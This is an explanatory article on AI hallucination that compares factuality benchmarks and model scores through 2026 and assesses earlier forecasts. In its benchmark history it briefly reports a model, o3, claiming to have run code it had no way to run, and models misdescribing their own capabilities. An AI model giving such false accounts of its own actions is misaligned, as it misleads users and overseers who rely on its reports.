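To show that a system without hallucinations is possible, Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It would meet AAAI's literal definition of factuality, but few people would want it as a replacement for ChatGPT. A useful system has to answer some questions when it is less than certain, so it will sometimes be wrong. If it answered only when it was at least 75% confident, up to a quarter of its answers could be false even if its confidence were perfectly calibrated. Raising the threshold to 99% would reduce that to one in a hundred at most, but the system would have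 to decline many questions it could probably have answered correctly.

OpenAI's optimism therefore depends partly on its definition of hallucination, which includes only confident errors. AAAI's definition of factuality rules out hedged errors too, so a researcher could accept OpenAI's whole argument and still disagree that factuality will soon be solved.

Long answers make the problem harder. Kalai and colleagues focus on single questions and would count a biography with even one falsehood as an error, though they grant that degrees of error would be more natural. If a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 36%. The model would have to drop or qualify its doubtful claims one by one, which is harder than declining to answer a question.

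Retrieval also does not remove the need to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing conclusive. By May 2026, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), efforts to improve reliability had begun to produce "greater accuracy, but not 100%", and users still tended to assume that polished answers were correct.

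Kambhampati doubts that any model can guarantee that its own output is correct, so he would pair models with verifiers, either people or other programs. This is compatible with most of what the companies are doing. He and OpenAI differ mainly on how well a model can detect its own errors. OpenAI argues that detecting errors takes much less computation than getting the answers right, and that it can be easier for a small model. For example, a small model with no Māori can decline a question in the language, while a model with some Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

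Another objection is commercial. Tim Sanders, an executive at the software marketplace G2, told Axios in 2025 that companies have no real incentive to show how confident a model is. "Accuracy costs money," he said. "Being helpful drives adoption." Changing the benchmarks would help where the problem comes from competition over test scores, but not if customers themselves preferred a chatbot that always answers. Such customers might be put off by OpenAI's more careful model, which declined to answer about half the questions on SimpleQA.

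## Whether newer models make fewer false statements

Newer models make fewer false statements, although the improvement came late and some new models were worse than the ones they replaced. In November 2025, even the best models gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones on a hard test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models. About a year later, the leading model gave more than ten right answers for each wrong one.

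Scores like these are easy to misread because testers use "hallucination rate" for several different things. Suppose that two models each face 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy) | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong (error rate) | 40 | 15 |
| Declined | 0 | 30 |
| Right minus wrong | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions the model didn't get right | 100% | 33% |

Model A is more accurate, but model B is more factual by AAAI's definition, since it made fewer false statements.

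### How the tests work

SimpleQA, the test that AAAI's panel relied on, has 4,326 short questions on subjects from history to television, so chance should move a score by only about 1.5 percentage points either way. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), OpenAI made the test hard on purpose because older trivia tests had become too easy. GPT-4o and Claude both got less than half right. OpenAI left open whether models that do well on short questions also make fewer errors in long answers, which can contain dozens of claims.

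Testers often summarize SimpleQA results with an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Model A would score 60 and model B about 65, so the F-score favors B for leaving more questions unanswered, but only slightly.

Some of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong, so a model could lose points for a correct answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a corrected set of 1,000 of the questions. Models must answer from memory, without search or other tools.

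Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) averages accuracy on four tests, which cover memory, web search, supplied documents and images. For the memory test, Google started with questions that interested many users and kept those that were hard for models. Wikipedia had to support every answer, so the facts were probably in the models' training data. A wrong answer is therefore more likely to be a failure of recall than a gap in that data. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* cautions newsrooms to consider who is doing the measuring, since Google also makes some of the models.

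Artificial Analysis' test, AA-Omniscience, penalizes wrong answers most heavily. Its main score is right answers minus wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Its "hallucination rate" is the last row of the table above. A rate of 50% means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half the time, not that half of all its answers were false.

The questions cover business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering. Artificial Analysis keeps some of them private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that models have memorised the public ones.

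These tests use deliberately hard questions, so error rates on them should be well above those in ordinary use. Test makers also replace questions that have become too easy. When Artificial Analysis did this in October 2026, most models' scores fell, although the models had not changed.

### The record since December 2024

The first results after AAAI's report showed newer models making more false statements. In April 2025, OpenAI published results for two new reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. On questions about people, o3 gave false answers 33% of the time and the smaller o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* called this unexpected, since people assume that each generation will improve. The article also covered a finding by Transluce, a research lab, that o3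 sometimes claimed to have run code when it had no way to do so.

AA-Omniscience shows what has happened since. Its leading scores have been:

| Date | Leading model | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | slightly above 0 |
| Until June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 40 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 |
| After the October 2026 revision | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |

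The last score is on the revised questions, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. But the revision made the test harder for most models, so the score probably understates the progress.

Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy, the hallucination rate and the main score, but the error rate has to come from a little algebra. If a is a model's accuracy and h its hallucination rate, its error rate is h(1 − a) and its main score is a − h(1 − a). Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Gemini 4 Carbon a main score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so its accuracy must be (0.54 + 0.11) ÷ 1.11, or about 59%. The same method gives these estimates for other models:

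| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | original | about 58% | about 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra | original | about 62% | about 19% |
| Claude Fable 5 | original | 65% | about 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | original | 67% | about 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | revised | 68% | about 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | revised | about 59% | about 5% |

The two OpenAI rows are the least certain. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, at the highest effort setting, the hallucination rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra and accuracy rose by 4 points. The estimates assume that Astra's main score at that setting was about 43, close to the 44 and 43 that Artificial Analysis lists for the next two settings down.

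Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon are real examples of models A and B. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon but gives more than four times as many wrong answers. It also did slightly worse on wrong answers than its predecessor, Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Fable 5 but guessed more often on questions it couldn't answer, and the two effects cancelled out in the main score.

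Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate on the revised test, at 4%. Its main score is outside the top three, so it can't have answered much more than 48% of the questions correctly. Its error rate must therefore be between about 2% and 4%.

OpenAI and Anthropic released newer flagships, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026. Artificial Analysis lists neither among the leaders, so the comparison is slightly out of date for those two companies.

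### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), lists a much lower score for the model, 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found from archived copies of the page that OpenAI changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and then changed them back. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI had given "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions.

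The benchmark probably doesn't measure knowledge of the world. OpenAI's announcement says that in one test Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities, which roughly matches the ratio between the benchmark figures of 12.2 and 4.2. False claims of that kind matter, as o3's imaginary computer code showed, and AAAI's definition of factuality covers them. But a model could describe itself accurately and still get facts about the world wrong, such as Einstein's birthday.

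OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more relevant test. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model, and checked whether newer models made the same error or any other. Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than Sol. But if Sol made some of the reported errors, the test included conversations chosen because Sol had failed on them, which would favor any new model.

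OpenAI also gave both models tasks that needed a web search when the search tool was unavailable. At the highest effort setting, Sol's final message omitted this problem ten times as often as Astra's.

### Answers with a web search

Many people now use chatbots that can search the web, so tests of memory alone may understate how accurate these chatbots are. Hacks/Hackers reported that search tools helped on Google's tests in December 2025. In more recent results on BrowseComp, an OpenAI test of whether a model can find obscure facts online, Astra scored 91.5%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 90.8% and Sol 90.4%.

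Without search, Sol nearly always guessed when it didn't know the answer. Search seems to have made up for most of its disadvantage against Astra in accuracy. But BrowseComp's headline score also measures accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the models gave false answers or admitted failure on the remaining 8% to 10% of questions, where they would be most likely to differ.

### What produced the gains

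Scale seems to help mainly with accuracy. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a strong correlation between size and accuracy on AA-Omniscience among open-weight models, whose sizes are public. In November 2025, it had suggested that size and training compute might explain why xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. This fits the theory that larger models can store more facts. But the correlation doesn't prove that size is the cause, since companies that build larger models may also use better data and methods.

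Even a small model can avoid false statements by declining to answer. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the original version of the test, at 1%. It is too small to answer many of the questions correctly, but it almost never gave a false answer.

The estimated error rate fell from 38% for Sol to about 19% for Astra. If Astra had gained 4 points of accuracy but still guessed as often as Sol, its error rate would have been about 35%. So roughly four fifths of the improvement came from guessing less often on questions it couldn't answer correctly.

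OpenAI hasn't explained in detail how it did this, but there is some evidence that model size wasn't the main reason. In *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, OpenAI says it used similar methods to bring Astra's advances in factuality to two faster, cheaper models. This evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI doesn't give the sizes of any of these models. Longer reasoning doesn't explain Astra's advantage over Sol either, since on conversations that users had flagged, the advantage was largest at the settings with the least reasoning.

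Earlier research also gives reasons to doubt that size or longer reasoning would be enough. In 2024, a study in *Nature* by Zhou and colleagues found that larger and more heavily fine-tuned models avoided fewer questions and more often gave answers that looked sensible but were wrong. In September 2025, Zhao, Hooi and Ng found that letting reasoning models think for longer did not consistently improve their accuracy on knowledge-heavy questions, including those in SimpleQA. Some models made more errors because they attempted questions they would otherwise have declined, and where errors fell, it was usually because the models declined more questions. Both studies tested models that are now old, and the recent gains show that developers can change this behaviour.

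In principle, scale could eventually reduce errors by itself, since a model that knows nearly everything rarely has to guess. But Gemini 4 Carbon achieved its error rate on AA-Omniscience with an accuracy of 59%, while a model that guessed as often as Claude Fable 5.1 would need an accuracy of about 93% to match that error rate.

### How the forecasts have fared

Sam Altman predicted a big improvement within two years, by June 2025, but it came more than a year late. In April 2025, OpenAI's own results showed that o3 made twice as many errors about people as o1. That November, the best models still gave about as many wrong answers as right ones on AA-Omniscience.

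Raza Habib's deadline of April 2025 fell in the same month as the o3 results, so he was wrong about the date too. His prediction about the method looks more accurate. He expected the solution to come from making better use of the knowledge already in models, and most of Astra's improvement seems to have come from identifying when it was likely to be wrong. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it achieved this by preserving the calibration that models have before fine-tuning, as he proposed.

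The sceptics' record is mixed as well. John Thickstun said in March 2025 that he had seen no evidence that highly factual models were close, which was accurate given the results at the time. Gemini 4 Carbon's score is such evidence, but only for short questions. Amr Awadallah's claim that models will always hallucinate has not been disproved, but it is consistent with any error rate above zero.

If "solved" means no false statements at all, the AAAI respondents who said "not soon" have been right so far. Even Gemini 4 Argon, the most cautious of the leading models, gives false answers to at least 2% of AA-Omniscience's questions. It keeps the rate this low only by often declining to answer, and it gets only about half of the questions right.

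A practical standard is whether errors are rare enough for a particular use. When Gemini 4 Carbon answers one of AA-Omniscience's hard questions rather than declining, it is wrong about one time in 14. For ordinary conversations, the available figures are older and second-hand. According to Aigazine, an AI news site, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompts resembling real ChatGPT use and found errors in 0.8% of claims, but at least one major error in 5.8% of responses. Current models may well do better.

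These error rates are good enough for lookups the user will check anyway or first drafts an editor will read. They are much too high for a chatbot that gives patients unchecked advice on what dose to take, so "not soon" still looks right for that use.
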